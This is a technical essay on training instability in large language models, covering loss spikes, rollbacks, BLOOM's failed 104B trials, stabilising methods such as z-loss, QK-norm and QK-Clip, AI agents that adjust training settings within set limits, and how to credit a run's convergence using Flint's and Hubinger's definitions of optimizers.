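The K2 Team had used the same kind of monitor for its previous model. *K2-V2* describes two tests that checked the same pair of conditions, a minimum and a peak within a sliding window, but at every step instead of every half hour. The milder test only sent a message, while the stricter one also restarted the job. When a severe spike appeared near step 464,000, the software relaunched the run and notified the team.

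The policy was to roll back only for wide spikes, because every restart uses extra computation and narrow spikes often correct themselves. The team had also seen wide spikes sometimes harm the model's performance on later tasks. The report presents this as an observation and doesn't compare runs with and without a rollback.

Other problems don't raise the loss. K2-V2's learning rate was supposed to decline to zero, partly because that schedule had done well in tests on a model with 257 million weights, reaching a validation loss of 2.815 compared with 2.845 for a schedule that stopped at 10% of the peak. In the main run, the team noticed that the loss and the overall size of the weights almost stopped changing once the learning rate fell below 1% of its peak, so it held the rate at that level, $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$, until the end.

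The team compared both schedules over the last 20,000 steps. The size of the weights kept drifting down with the constant rate but levelled off with the original schedule, which the team suspects happened because the updates had become too small for the number format. The comparison doesn't show that the change produced a better model, since weights can keep moving without improving. A loss that has stopped falling triggers neither test, so only a person who looked beyond the alarms could have made the change.

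Benchmark scores can also fall while the loss looks normal. About 20,000 steps into mid-training, the 3.7B K2-Horizon model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, fell by about 28 percentage points, and its score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, fell by about 15. The loss did not spike. Both scores had recovered by the next evaluation, so an engineer who had rolled back the run immediately would have discarded good training. The monitor tracks only the training loss, so it would have missed the drop even if it had lasted.

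### AI agents as operators

In 2026, developers began to describe AI agents that do some of this work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company's research team used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for that model. But an agent can do this without permission to stop or rewind the run.

*AI Training Manager* (2026) gives a language model limited permission of this kind. The model reads measurements from a run in progress, picks a change and observes the effect. It can adjust only certain settings, such as the learning rate or the strength of regularization, and a conventional program checks that each change stays within fixed limits. In a test on TinyStories, a small collection of simple stories, the researchers provoked overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and does worse on new text. The supervising model cut the final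 validation loss by 54.3%. Because the run was set up to go wrong, there was a lot of room for improvement, so the result is weak evidence about large runs that mostly go well.

*AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the Chinese company Meituan, gives the most detailed account. Its system uses eight agents to supervise reinforcement learning. Four of them watch the training signals, the generated answers, the test scores, and the speed and health of the job. When one reports a fault or a plateau, three others propose remedies, check them against the code and the logs, and vote. The last agent approves or rejects the result. It can apply some changes while training continues, but for others it restarts the run from a checkpoint. Researchers still set the task, the data and the budget, and the agents can't change how the model is evaluated.

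In the longest test, AutoRL supervised the training of a coding model on 224 GPUs for 14.7 days. Of the run's 11 failures, seven came from NaNs, three from worker or communication faults, and one from a repair the agents had made. To stop the NaNs, the agents had lowered the learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$, limited the size of the updates more tightly, and raised the numerical precision in several places. One of these precision changes made two parts of the code incompatible. The agents switched it off, kept the others and resumed from step 22.

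Several attempts started from this checkpoint, much as in the K2-Horizon loop, but the agents changed the settings along the way. The share of software tasks the model solved on the first try rose from 52.3% to a peak of 65.1% and ended at 63.2%. The result shows that the agents kept the run going, but it doesn't show that they improved the model, because reinforcement learning should raise this score anyway and there was no matching run with human operators.

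Because software made these changes, a count of human interventions would put the run at zero although its settings changed repeatedly.

In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues compared three supervisors by training a model with 4 billion weights on mathematics problems under each one. Each supervisor had a budget of 273 steps, including repeated steps.

| Supervisor | Language model behind it | Furthest step reached | Best accuracy |
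|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRL | GPT-6.1 Sol | 273 | 41.6% |
| AutoRL | GLM-5.2 | 193 | 32.9% |
| Codex | GPT-6.1 Sol | 151 | 32.1% |

A run with fixed settings and no supervisor reached 31.3% within 190 steps. Codex scored less than a point higher, and 122 of its 273 steps repeated earlier ones because it restarted the run for every change and rolled back four times. AutoRL with the stronger language model undid four of its 20 changes without rewinding. With the weaker model, AutoRL's advantage over Codex almost disappeared. Each row appears to be a single run, so only the first row clearly differs from the others.

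The agents in the best run made 131 initial proposals. Of these, 110 concerned errors in the training data or in the program that scored the answers, and 12 concerned settings such as clipping thresholds. Three would have changed the update rule by selecting or weighting the gradients differently, and the agents adopted none of them.

Reinforcement learning also gives agents more time to think. The coding run advanced 79 steps in 352 hours, or one every four and a half hours, while the 375B K2-Horizon run took 450,000 steps. A pre-training run could pass several more checkpoints or repeat the same spike while agents held a long debate. An agent that noticed the loop at step 200,500 after three or four attempts would still have saved most of a day. However, none of these accounts describes an agent deciding how far to rewind a large pre-training run.

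## Preventing instability before the run starts

Developers can also make loss spikes less likely before a run starts by choosing the number format, data, starting weights and architecture carefully. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that BigScience trained in 2022, is a good test of this approach because the same engineers had already spent months failing to train a smaller model.

### The failed 104B trials

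The smaller model had 104 billion weights and used the standard GPT-2 design from the Megatron library. *Research workshop on large language models*, BigScience's index of the project's runs, describes the model as having extra-wide layers and gives its purpose as learning how to deal with instabilities.

Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, a chapter of the ML Engineering handbook, show that many attempts to train BigScience's 104B model diverged. Some diverged after a spike and others without one, and in some series each restart got a little further before the loss rose again. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* reports that the engineers spent several months on the model and calls it a "complete failure". The engineers numbered their trials, and the log files for trial 12-f in BigScience's *tr8-104B-logs* start on 5 November 2021, the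 day Meta launched run 11 of OPT-175B.

The team tried most of the remedies others have used during a run. It rolled the run back and skipped data, and it halved the learning rate, which helped until a huge spike at step 11,500 that took about 2,000 steps to pass. Changing the random seed usually moved the problem elsewhere. *BLOOM* (2024), the project's main paper, reports that new values for Adam's constants, weight decay and clipping didn't help either, and that a rewound run usually failed again later. Chen and colleagues saw much the same in small models, and the DeepSeek team did in much larger ones.

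The people involved later stressed different causes. *BLOOM* offers the 16-bit number format only as a hypothesis. Bekman and Foreman name both the format and a lot of garbage in the data. In another chapter of the handbook, *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* (2024), they stress the size of the random starting weights.

### Starting weights that suit the width

By default, Megatron drew the starting weights from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. The 104B model couldn't get past its first few thousand steps until the engineers reduced this value.

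A short calculation shows why the right value depends on the width of the model. Suppose a layer receives $d$ independent inputs with a variance of 1 and multiplies them by weights with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Each output is a sum of $d$ products, so its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Queries and keys both have this spread. After the usual division by the square root of their length, the attention scores have a standard deviation of

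$$\left(\sigma\sqrt{d}\right)^2 = \sigma^2 d .$$

With $\sigma = 0.02$, this is 0.3 for the smallest GPT-2 model, which is 768 wide, and 4.6 for the 104B model, which was 11,600 wide. If two tokens' scores differ by 4.6, one gets 100 times as much attention as the other. The 104B model therefore started out with sharply concentrated attention, which other models develop only after long training.

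The BLOOM team borrowed the formula $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{3d}$ from a model with 530 billion weights. It gives the scores a standard deviation of 1/3 at any width $d$. BLOOM's width is 14,336, so $\sigma$ was 0.0048, about a quarter of the default. Bekman and Foreman count this among the crucial reasons for BLOOM's stability. It can't have been enough on its own, because the 104B trials kept diverging after the engineers reduced their starting weights too.

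### Number format, data and embeddings

The 104B trials ran in FP16 on older V100 GPUs. The largest number FP16 can represent is 65,504, so even 256 × 256 (65,536) overflows. BLOOM used BF16, whose much wider range meant overflow was no longer a practical danger. The team could switch only because it got access to newer A100 GPUs, which support BF16. Earlier format changes also depended on hardware support, according to Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025).

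BF16 rounds more coarsely than FP16, so small gradients can be lost when the software adds up many of them. At full batch size, each of the eight copies of BLOOM processed its share of the batch in 128 pieces and summed the gradients from those pieces. Between 64 and 128, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so a running total of 100 would stay at 100 if the next piece added 0.2. In January 2022, two months before the run, the engineer Olatunji Ruwase wrote an optimizer that keeps these totals in 32 bits.

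*BLOOM* reports that BF16 solved the instability. But FP16 alone can't explain the failures, because BigScience also trained five smaller BLOOM models in FP16, with up to 7.1 billion weights, and those runs finished. FP16 seems to become a problem only in larger models, perhaps because wider layers sum more products and so produce larger numbers.

The evidence that data causes instability is weaker. BigScience used much cleaner text for BLOOM, but it changed everything else at the same time, so the effect of the text can't be separated out. Bekman and Foreman themselves warn that an engineer who reads the batch before a spike will probably find nothing unusual, because the problem often starts many steps earlier.

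The third change concerned the token embeddings. BLOOM normalizes them before the first block, which brings their standard deviation to about 1. The limit that Takase and colleagues derived for how much a feed-forward block can enlarge the gradient shows why this might help. BLOOM's feed-forward blocks are four times as wide inside as outside. With 70 layers, the software also divides the starting weights of each block's second matrix by $\sqrt{2 \times 70}$. For the first block, the limit becomes

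$$1 + \frac{9d\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{140}\;\sigma_x} = 1 + \frac{3}{\sqrt{140}\;\sigma_x} \approx 1 + \frac{0.25}{\sigma_x},$$

where $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the block's input. If the embeddings entered with the same spread as the other weights, 0.0048, the limit would be about 54. After normalization, it is 1.25.

The team had found that the extra normalization layer made models worse at tasks for which they had seen no examples, but kept it to avoid instabilities. The team acknowledges that the layer may have been unnecessary with BF16, since the trials that favoured the layer had used FP16. A team with one chance at a run of three and a half months may well accept a slightly worse model in return for a lower risk of losing the run, though it can't tell afterwards whether the layer was needed.

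BLOOM also used a different method for encoding token positions, called ALiBi, which had made training smoother in smaller tests. BLOOM's success shows that the combination worked, but as with Meta's move from run 11 to run 12, the team changed too much at once for anyone to tell which parts mattered.

### BLOOM in operation

BLOOM's loss spiked once and recovered in about 200 steps, which is almost six hours at the full-batch speed of 105 seconds per step. A less patient team might have rolled back to an earlier checkpoint in that time.

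Much of the remaining work was routine. The technical notes in BigScience's *tr11 176B ML* describe a cluster of 416 GPUs, with 384 in use and 32 in reserve. Every hour, a script checked that the job was running or queued. The team later got exclusive use of its machines, so a queued job became a sign of trouble, and the notes include a reminder to add an email alert for this.

The supercomputer limited each job to 100 hours, so the training program saved a checkpoint and stopped after 99 hours and 50 minutes, and the next job in a prepared series took over. If this limit applied throughout the run's 109-day first pass through the data, it alone caused at least 26 planned restarts. The program also checked for a specific file before every step and stopped if it found one. This let anyone on the team halt the run, even though the cluster didn't allow users to stop each other's jobs.

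One or two GPUs failed each week, and spares took over automatically. With a checkpoint every three hours, each failure meant repeating an hour and a half of work on average, so failures took up 1% to 2% of the running time. The interval in the notes was originally 250 steps, about eight hours at full batch size. After an overnight crash wiped out a few hours of work, the engineers argued for saving more often.

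Software problems caused longer stops. A deadlock in PyTorch's data loader and a shortage of disk space each halted training for five to ten hours. Jobs on 40 or more servers also tended to hang, for complex reasons according to the notes. The engineers fixed this by making the software wait for each GPU operation to finish before issuing the next. This slowed training very little, although in theory it should have slowed it considerably.

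*BLOOM* reports that "human intervention was less necessary than in comparable projects", and cites OPT-175B. BigScience still intervened for reasons other than problems with the loss. During the run, other researchers published new estimates of how much data a model of a given size needs, and BigScience added 25 billion tokens of repeated text to the planned 341 billion. In July 2022, it also moved the run from 48 servers to 24, which required a 50-minute conversion of the checkpoint.

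### Keeping scores within bounds

BLOOM's engineers mostly removed conditions they suspected of causing instability. Other teams have added limits on values that tend to grow during training, such as output scores and attention scores.

PaLM's engineers introduced z-loss to stop the output scores from drifting. Let $z_j$ be the score of token $j$ and $Z = \sum_j e^{z_j}$ the number by which softmax divides to get probabilities. Z-loss adds a penalty to the training loss,

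$$L_z = 10^{-4}\,(\ln Z)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L_z}{\partial z_j} = 2 \times 10^{-4}\; p_j \ln Z ,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$. The gradients of the ordinary loss add up to zero across the vocabulary, so they don't oppose a drift that all scores share. The gradients of the penalty add up to $2 \times 10^{-4} \ln Z$, which pushes the scores back.

For example, if two tokens have scores of 0 and 1 and both scores drift down by 10, the penalty is 0.008, which is small compared with a typical loss. If they drift down by 257, far enough for BF16 to round both to −256, the penalty is about 6.5.

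Z-loss kept the output scores under control in Chen and colleagues' small models. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* reports that it did the same late in a cooldown. But PaLM still had about 20 loss spikes with it.

QK-norm deals with the attention scores. If a query $q$ and a key $k$ each consist of $n$ numbers, the model first rescales both to length $\sqrt{n}$:

$$\hat q = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{q}{\|q\|}, \qquad \hat k = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{k}{\|k\|}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{\hat q \cdot \hat k}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

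The score is then $\sqrt{n}$ times the cosine of the angle between the query and the key. With $n = 128$, the score always lies between −11.3 and 11.3, and doubling all the query weights no longer changes it. Many models then multiply the rescaled queries and keys by adjustable factors, so scores can still grow if these factors grow.

The branches of Marin's 32B run are the most direct test of QK-norm so far in a large model. But other models have trained well without QK-norm, so a team can't easily tell in advance whether a model will need it.

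Moonshot AI used a method other than QK-norm for its trillion-weight model, described in *Kimi K2* (2025). QK-norm wouldn't work because the model's attention blocks store keys in a compressed form and don't reconstruct them in full when the finished model generates text. The team also wanted to use Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of scaling each weight's update separately. In a trial of Muon on a model with 53 billion weights, the largest attention scores rose above 1,000.

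The team's solution, called QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the scores. An attention block has several heads, which each compute their own queries and keys. After every update, the software looks up the largest score $S_h$ that head $h$ produced in that step and compares it with a cap $\tau$, which was 100 for Kimi K2:

$$\gamma_h = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{S_h}\right), \qquad W_q^h \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma_h}\,W_q^h, \qquad W_k^h \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma_h}\,W_k^h .$$

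Here $W_q^h$ and $W_k^h$ are the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys. If the largest score is 400, $\gamma_h$ is 1/4 and the software halves every entry in both matrices, so the same input would give a score of 100. In Kimi K2, all heads share part of the key, so the software leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full $\gamma_h$.

QK-Clip acts after the update, so a score above the cap can still affect one step. Unlike QK-norm, it does not change heads whose scores stay below the cap. Kimi K2's largest score reached 100 early in the run and came down without clipping after about 30% of the steps.

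Moonshot AI also tested whether the clipping does harm, and found that it had a negligible effect on the loss in a model with 3 billion weights and a much stricter cap of 30. The evidence that clipping prevents spikes is less direct, because the company didn't train the trillion-weight model without it. The trial with 53 billion weights shows that the scores would probably have grown without clipping, but not that the loss would have spiked.

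QK-Clip automates some of the interventions that people made during OPT-175B's training. It acts within the same step and changes only the attention head that needs it, whereas lowering the learning rate affects the entire model.

### What developers mean by a stable run

Several developers of large mixture-of-experts models report that their pre-training needed almost no intervention. DeepSeek says this in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), Moonshot AI in *Kimi K2*, and the Chinese company StepFun in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). The table compares these claims with BLOOM's record and the K2 Team's counts for its largest model.

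| Model | Weights | Training tokens | What the developers report |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | One spike, which recovered |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | No irrecoverable spikes and no rollbacks |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | No spikes |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 196 billion | 17.2 trillion | One transient spike |
| K2-Horizon, largest | 375 billion | 15.1 trillion | 154 spikes on the accepted trajectory, 40 rollbacks |

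DeepSeek's claim would be true even if its run had any number of spikes that passed by themselves. The K2-Horizon model with 3.7 billion weights had 225 spikes on its accepted trajectory and one rollback, and without that rollback the K2 Team could have made the same claim.

Moonshot AI makes the strongest claim and supports it with an unsmoothed plot of the loss at every step except at the very beginning. But it gives no threshold for what counts as a spike. The K2 Team's detector picked up single-step rises of about 0.06, which would be hard to see on a plot of a whole run.

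K2-Horizon's largest model kept one spike per 98 billion tokens. At that rate, Kimi K2 would have had about 158 spikes and Step 3.5 Flash about 175. Different definitions of a spike could explain many of these, but not the whole gap. Some of K2-Horizon's spikes took the loss above 5, and any team would have noticed those. DeepSeek-V3 also had no rollbacks, while K2-Horizon had 40, and a rollback doesn't depend on the detector's sensitivity. BigScience and the K2 Team published step-by-step logs, so outsiders could apply the same detector to both runs. For the other three models, readers have to rely on the developers' descriptions.

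These reports don't show a steady trend towards smoother runs. DeepSeek needed no rollbacks for V3 in 2024, but for V4 in 2026 it reported that spikes returned after rollbacks until it changed how the models route tokens. K2-Horizon is as recent as V4. Developers also have more reason to report a smooth run than a rough one, so published claims probably overstate how common smooth runs are.

Lower-precision number formats may also bring back problems that BF16 had solved. The Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* reports on nearly a thousand language models trained in newer formats, in which blocks of numbers share a scaling factor. Every combination of formats tested eventually led to instability, especially in larger models that trained for longer. Even the largest of these runs used almost 8,000 times less computation than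 BLOOM. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with much of its arithmetic in 8 bits and without a rollback, so the problem is avoidable, but its developers had tested their version of the format extensively beforehand.

### The work before a quiet run

A run with one spike or none may still have needed a lot of engineering. BLOOM's records allow a rough check, because they list much of the work done before the run. Launay's slides from the time, *Challenges in Bringing Large Language Models to the Market* (2022), add a figure for the search for a fast setup.

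| Work before BLOOM's final run | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with 104 billion weights | At least 12 numbered trials, some with several variants | Stability |
| Run with 13 billion weights | 1 | Practice at a smaller scale |
| Runs with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights | 13 | Baselines for design and scaling |
| Configurations of the software and hardware | More than 100 | Speed |

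The 13B-parameter run had many loss spikes, some huge, but recovered quickly from all of them. It would therefore have been a poor guide to the 104B run, which often didn't recover.

BigScience estimated that BLOOM's final run produced about 37% of the carbon emissions from all the project's computing, while intermediate runs, evaluation and other work produced 63%. Meta put total emissions for OPT-175B at roughly twice those of its final run, so other work accounted for about half. BLOOM's final run was much more stable than OPT-175B's, but a larger share of its project's emissions came from other work. Much of that work had nothing to do with stability, so preventing instability accounted for less than the full 63%.

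Hugging Face assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to preparing and running the project's training, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed developers contributed many weeks of work. By comparison, Meta's team for OPT-175B had five engineers.

Records for the newer models are less complete, but they also show extensive preparation. StepFun built a monitoring server that continuously collects measurements from each small portion of a batch without pausing training. With it, the team found three kinds of failure in large mixture-of-experts models: rounding problems in Muon, collapsed experts, and activations that grew out of control in parts of the network. An alarm on the overall loss could easily miss such faults while they affect only one layer or a few experts.

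*Step 3.5 Flash* also describes test runs of the architecture. StepFun trained four versions of a model with 30 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens each, and two versions of one with 100 billion. If computation is proportional to the number of tokens times the number of weights used per token, the four smaller runs together took about 9% as much computation as the final pre-training. StepFun used the test runs to compare the speed and quality of different arrangements of the attention layers, so they are evidence of careful design in general rather than of work on stability.

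Before the main run, DeepSeek tested the stability of its 8-bit format by training two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, in both that format and BF16. The losses in the two formats stayed within 0.25% of each other. DeepSeek also learned from a small model, with 16 billion weights, that another way of rounding the gradients could make training diverge. Its often-quoted training cost of about $5.6 million covers only the official run, not earlier research and experiments.

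Prevention isn't always better than repair. A rollback uses extra computation only when something goes wrong, while a preventive method may slow down every step or, like BLOOM's embedding normalization, make the model slightly worse. The rollbacks of the largest K2-Horizon model discarded, at a minimum, nearly 4% of the run's length. A method that prevented them all would have saved computation only if it slowed training by less than about that much, although it would also have spared the team the long loop of failed resumes.

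Other teams can reuse preventive methods, whereas a rollback helps only the run it is used on. BLOOM's engineers took their formula for the starting weights from an earlier project and the idea of normalizing embeddings from an open-source library. A team that copies a proven recipe today may need little new engineering for a stable run, because others have already worked through the failures. But the recipe may not work at a new size. Marin's engineers reused most of their 8B recipe for the 32B model and had to change the architecture after 80,000 steps.

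## How much of a run's convergence comes from outside the update rule

Large language models rarely converge in the mathematical sense. Training ends when the planned data or computing budget runs out, usually while the loss is still falling slowly. In practice, a run has converged if its loss is low by then. Asking how much of that result comes from outside the update rule can mean three things:

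- completion: would the run have reached its planned end without the help?
- loss: how much higher would the final loss have been?
- direction: how far did the help determine which weights the run ended with?

### Restarts, rollbacks and mid-run changes

Llama 3's failure rate showed that large runs can't be completed without restarts. Small runs are restarted too. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a public run of 80,957 steps that took 27.8 days of training. Engineering problems split it into seven segments.

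The effect of restarts on the loss can look much smaller. Imagine that Meta had no checkpoints, started again from step zero after each of Llama 3's 419 unexpected stops in 54 days, and kept the best model. If the stops came at random, the longest undisturbed stretch would have lasted about 20 hours, or 1/63 of the 54 days. Loss typically falls as a small power of the amount of training, and the OPEN-1B team fitted a curve of this kind to its own run, $L(T) = A\,T^{-\alpha}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, a value assumed here for illustration, cutting the training to 1/63 multiplies the final loss by

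$$63^{0.05} \approx 1.23 .$$

A final loss of 2.00 would become 2.46. An untrained model starts at about 12, so the best short attempt would have achieved 95% of the drop in loss. The remaining 5% is still valuable because it raises the typical probability of the right token from 8.5% to 13.5%.

Restarts have almost no effect on the model a run produces, even when people do them by hand. The *Salamandra Technical Report* says that the developers requeued interrupted jobs manually, but the model would have come out nearly the same if software had done it.

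It is harder to tell whether a run needs its rollbacks. In the largest K2-Horizon run, more than forty resumes from step 200,500 failed before a deeper rollback succeeded, but this may not mean that the deeper rollback was necessary. The one failed attempt that *K2-Horizon* plots in detail, from an earlier bad stretch, stopped only three steps after the loss passed 9. If the other attempts ended as quickly, they show that the spike kept recurring, but not that the model could never have recovered from it.

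Small experiments can supply the missing comparison between runs with and without intervention. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) reports experiments that deliberately disturbed the training of networks with and without a program that restores an earlier state after an unusually harmful update. An image-recognition network without the program recovered slowly and unevenly, while the one with it had a smaller rise in loss and recovered sooner. The unprotected network's weights also grew after a disturbance and stayed larger, while the protected run returned to its normal course.

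In that experiment, the rollback mainly saved time for the image network. But the researchers had injected the fault themselves, so rolling back was almost certain to remove it. Rollbacks are less reliable when the instability comes from the model's own weights, as in the small models where Chen and colleagues found that spikes soon returned.

Mid-run changes can steer a run that would finish without them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports few loss spikes and no interventions to correct divergence, but Meta's engineers changed the data several times during pre-training. They raised the share of non-English and mathematical text, added more recent web pages, and cut back sources they later judged lower quality. These changes affected what the model learned, but their effect on the loss is hard to define because the same weights have a different loss on a different mixture of text.

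| Help | Completion | Final loss | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart after a hardware failure | Essential in large runs | Higher without it | Almost none |
| Rollback after a spike | Perhaps essential in some runs | Effect unknown in large runs | Selects among paths |
| Lower learning rate after a divergence | Perhaps essential for OPT-175B | Effect unknown | Changes the size of later updates |
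| New data mixture | Not essential for Llama 3 | Hard to compare | Changes what the model learns |

### Why a percentage misleads

Game theory has a standard method for dividing a joint result among its contributors, the Shapley value. It adds the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each the average of what its arrival adds. Let $U$ be the update rule, $R$ the restarts and $v$ the value of what a group can achieve. The share of the restarts is

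$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(R) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(U,R) - v(U)\big].$$

If only a completed run counts, $v(U,R)$ is 1 and all the other values are 0, so the restarts and the update rule each get exactly one half. The split would be the same with three restarts or 419, and it does not depend on the trillions of calculations the update rule needs between restarts.

The shares also depend on how finely we divide the work. Recovery needs a way to detect failures, a saved checkpoint and a replacement machine. If we count these as three contributors, all necessary, then each of them gets a quarter, as does the update rule. Recovery's share rises from 50% to 75%, although nothing about the run has changed. Adding the electricity supply as a fifth contributor would lower the update rule's share to 20%.

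A different measure of success changes the answer again. Suppose the value is the share of the total fall in loss, as in the example without checkpoints. The update rule alone then achieves 0.954, both together achieve 1, and restarts alone achieve nothing:

$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.954) \approx 0.02 .$$

Restarts now get 2% of the credit for the same run. Both calculations are correct, but one measures completion and the other measures loss.

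Counting the information in people's choices seems a better way to measure direction. The largest K2-Horizon run had 40 rollbacks. With checkpoints 250 steps apart and a deepest rollback of 4,217 steps, each was a choice among roughly 16 checkpoints. Choosing one of 16 equally likely options takes $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, so the 40 choices carry

$$40 \times \log_2 16 = 160 \text{ bits},$$

or 20 bytes, about as much as a short phrase. The model's 375 billion weights, stored in 16 bits each, take up 6 trillion bits.

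Even the figure of 160 bits is uncertain. If half the rollbacks went back the same distance and the rest were spread evenly over the other 15 distances, the total would be about 118 bits. A rollback by the K2 Team's monitor adds no bits, because a fixed rule determines where training resumes. The timing of the rollbacks would add about 590 bits if all 40 were chosen freely from 450,000 steps, but 35 of them followed a spike, so the spikes largely determined when they happened.

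A few bits can also decide whether a run succeeds, because the number of bits measures how many options a choice excluded and not how much depended on it. In the earlier example with 20 dangerous stretches, each attempt at a stretch had a one in four chance of success. Selecting a successful attempt takes two bits per stretch, and the total of 40 bits raises the run's chance of success from one in a trillion to near certainty. A choice among eight learning rates carries only three bits, but it changes the size of every later update to every weight. Reversing the sign of the updates takes one bit and would make the loss rise instead of fall.

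### Flint's optimizing systems

One can ask what the whole system can withstand instead of dividing up the credit, as AI safety researcher Alex Flint does in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way. A ball in a valley is a simple case. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone pushes it on the way.

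Flint's main computational example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It repeats the step

$$x \leftarrow x - 0.001 \times 4x\,(x^2 - 2).$$

If someone overwrites $x$ with 3 while the program is running, the next steps bring $x$ back towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

The basin is smaller than Flint assumes in counting every number the computer can represent as a possible starting point. Overwriting $x$ with −1 makes it converge to the negative root, −1.414. Beyond about ±22.4, each step overshoots by more than the last and $x$ grows without limit. A disturbance that is too large for the step size can therefore make $x$ diverge, much as excessive curvature can make a training run diverge.

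Gradient descent can't repair the computer that runs it, so cutting a wire or scrambling the program can stop the calculation. Flint therefore counts a state as part of the basin only if a viable computer is running the algorithm. He calls a system dualistic if it has a separate part that does the optimizing. Such systems may withstand large changes to the thing they optimize but fail after a tiny change to the optimizing part.

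In a training run, the update rule changes the weights and Adam's averages, while the GPUs, the code and the data loader carry out the updates. The update rule still works well after small changes to the weights. On the defective machines that Ma and colleagues tested, the weights drifted but the loss curves barely changed. Many different sets of weights have a low loss, so these runs had drifted to other weights with a low loss.

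The software around the update rule also affects how large a disturbance a run can withstand. *Numbat* (2026) describes a machine-learning system written from scratch, where three combined faults froze training. A problem with the initial weights amplified an error in converting between number formats, which made the loss scale collapse. A comparison run that used only 32-bit numbers recovered by itself within seven steps.

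### Three boundaries for the same run

Flint's definition applies to a whole system, so the answer depends on what we count as part of the system. The narrowest system contains only the update rule and the hardware it needs, while that hardware works. A wider one adds the software that replaces machines, loads checkpoints and monitors the loss. The widest also includes the engineers. In each case, we take the target to be any set of weights with a low loss on the chosen text.

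| Disturbance | Update rule on working hardware | With recovery software | With engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to the weights | Usually survives | Usually survives | Usually survives |
| Narrow loss spike | Usually survives | Usually survives | Usually survives |
| Dead GPU | Stops | Survives | Survives |
| Spike that recurs after each restart | Unknown | Can get stuck | Survived in K2-Horizon |
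| Bug that slows learning while the loss falls | Runs on with a worse result | Usually runs on too | Survives if someone notices |
| Data running out early | Stops or repeats old text | Stops or repeats old text | Survives if new data exist |
| Permanent loss of the cluster | Stops | Stops | Survives only with another cluster |

By this test, the update rule on working hardware is already an optimizing system, but a fragile one. In a run on thousands of GPUs, some hardware soon fails, which puts the run outside the basin. Recovery software lets the run survive the most common failures, and engineers handle rarer problems that nobody has written a program for.

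Flint describes a close parallel, in which a robot watches over a ball rolling down a valley. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier that gravity can't get it past. This makes the system more robust but also adds new ways to fail, since a damaged robot might carry the ball uphill.

Interventions from outside the update rule can help or hurt a training run. The K2 Team's monitor helped its run recover from some loss spikes but got stuck on another. Marin's engineers may have made a spike worse by accidentally switching off a limit on update sizes.

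People may also notice a problem late. In an early attempt with Numbat, the model stayed at about a fifth of its target score for 43 epochs (passes through the data), or about a day and a half, before anyone noticed. The loss kept falling during that time and nothing crashed. The team then replaced manual monitoring with an automatic check that compared each stage with a reference run. The check ran 1,403 times during the completed training and found no violations.

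An optimizing system has to move towards its target as well as survive disturbances. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes six successive attempts to train a model on software tasks by reinforcement learning. The last attempt stayed stable up to step 146, but the model was not learning.

A run that continues after a data change hasn't always survived a disturbance either. If the target is a low loss on the original text, switching to other text gives the system a new target. Flint calls a system retargetable if a tiny physical change can give it a different goal. Meta's engineers could shift Llama 3 towards mathematics by changing a few numbers in the data settings. If the target is instead a useful model, the same change is a correction that keeps the run moving towards it. But the update rule has no access to that target, so only the widest boundary contains anything that aims at it.

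A review posted beneath *The ground of optimization* objects that the definition is essentially the standard mathematical idea of an attractor, and that it treats a system as either reaching the target set or not, while many goals come in degrees. The second objection matters for training runs because a loss of 2.1 is better than 2.2, but no natural line separates success from failure. The definition helps in asking which disturbances a run can survive, but not in measuring how much better the final model became.

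### Which parts search for a low loss

Other definitions depend on how the system works internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score well on a goal it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

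"Risks from Learned Optimization" counts learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible weights, so the update rule qualifies. Engineers also qualify when they compare checkpoints and learning rates to find a way past a loss spike. When they retune Adam, they act as what the paper calls a meta-optimizer, whose task is to produce a good optimizer, such as a system that helps tune gradient descent. The program that replaces a dead GPU is not an optimizer in this sense. Engineers designed it to help the run reach a low loss, but it does the same thing whether the loss is high or low. It resembles the paper's example of a bottle cap, which people designed to keep water in a bottle but which does no searching itself.

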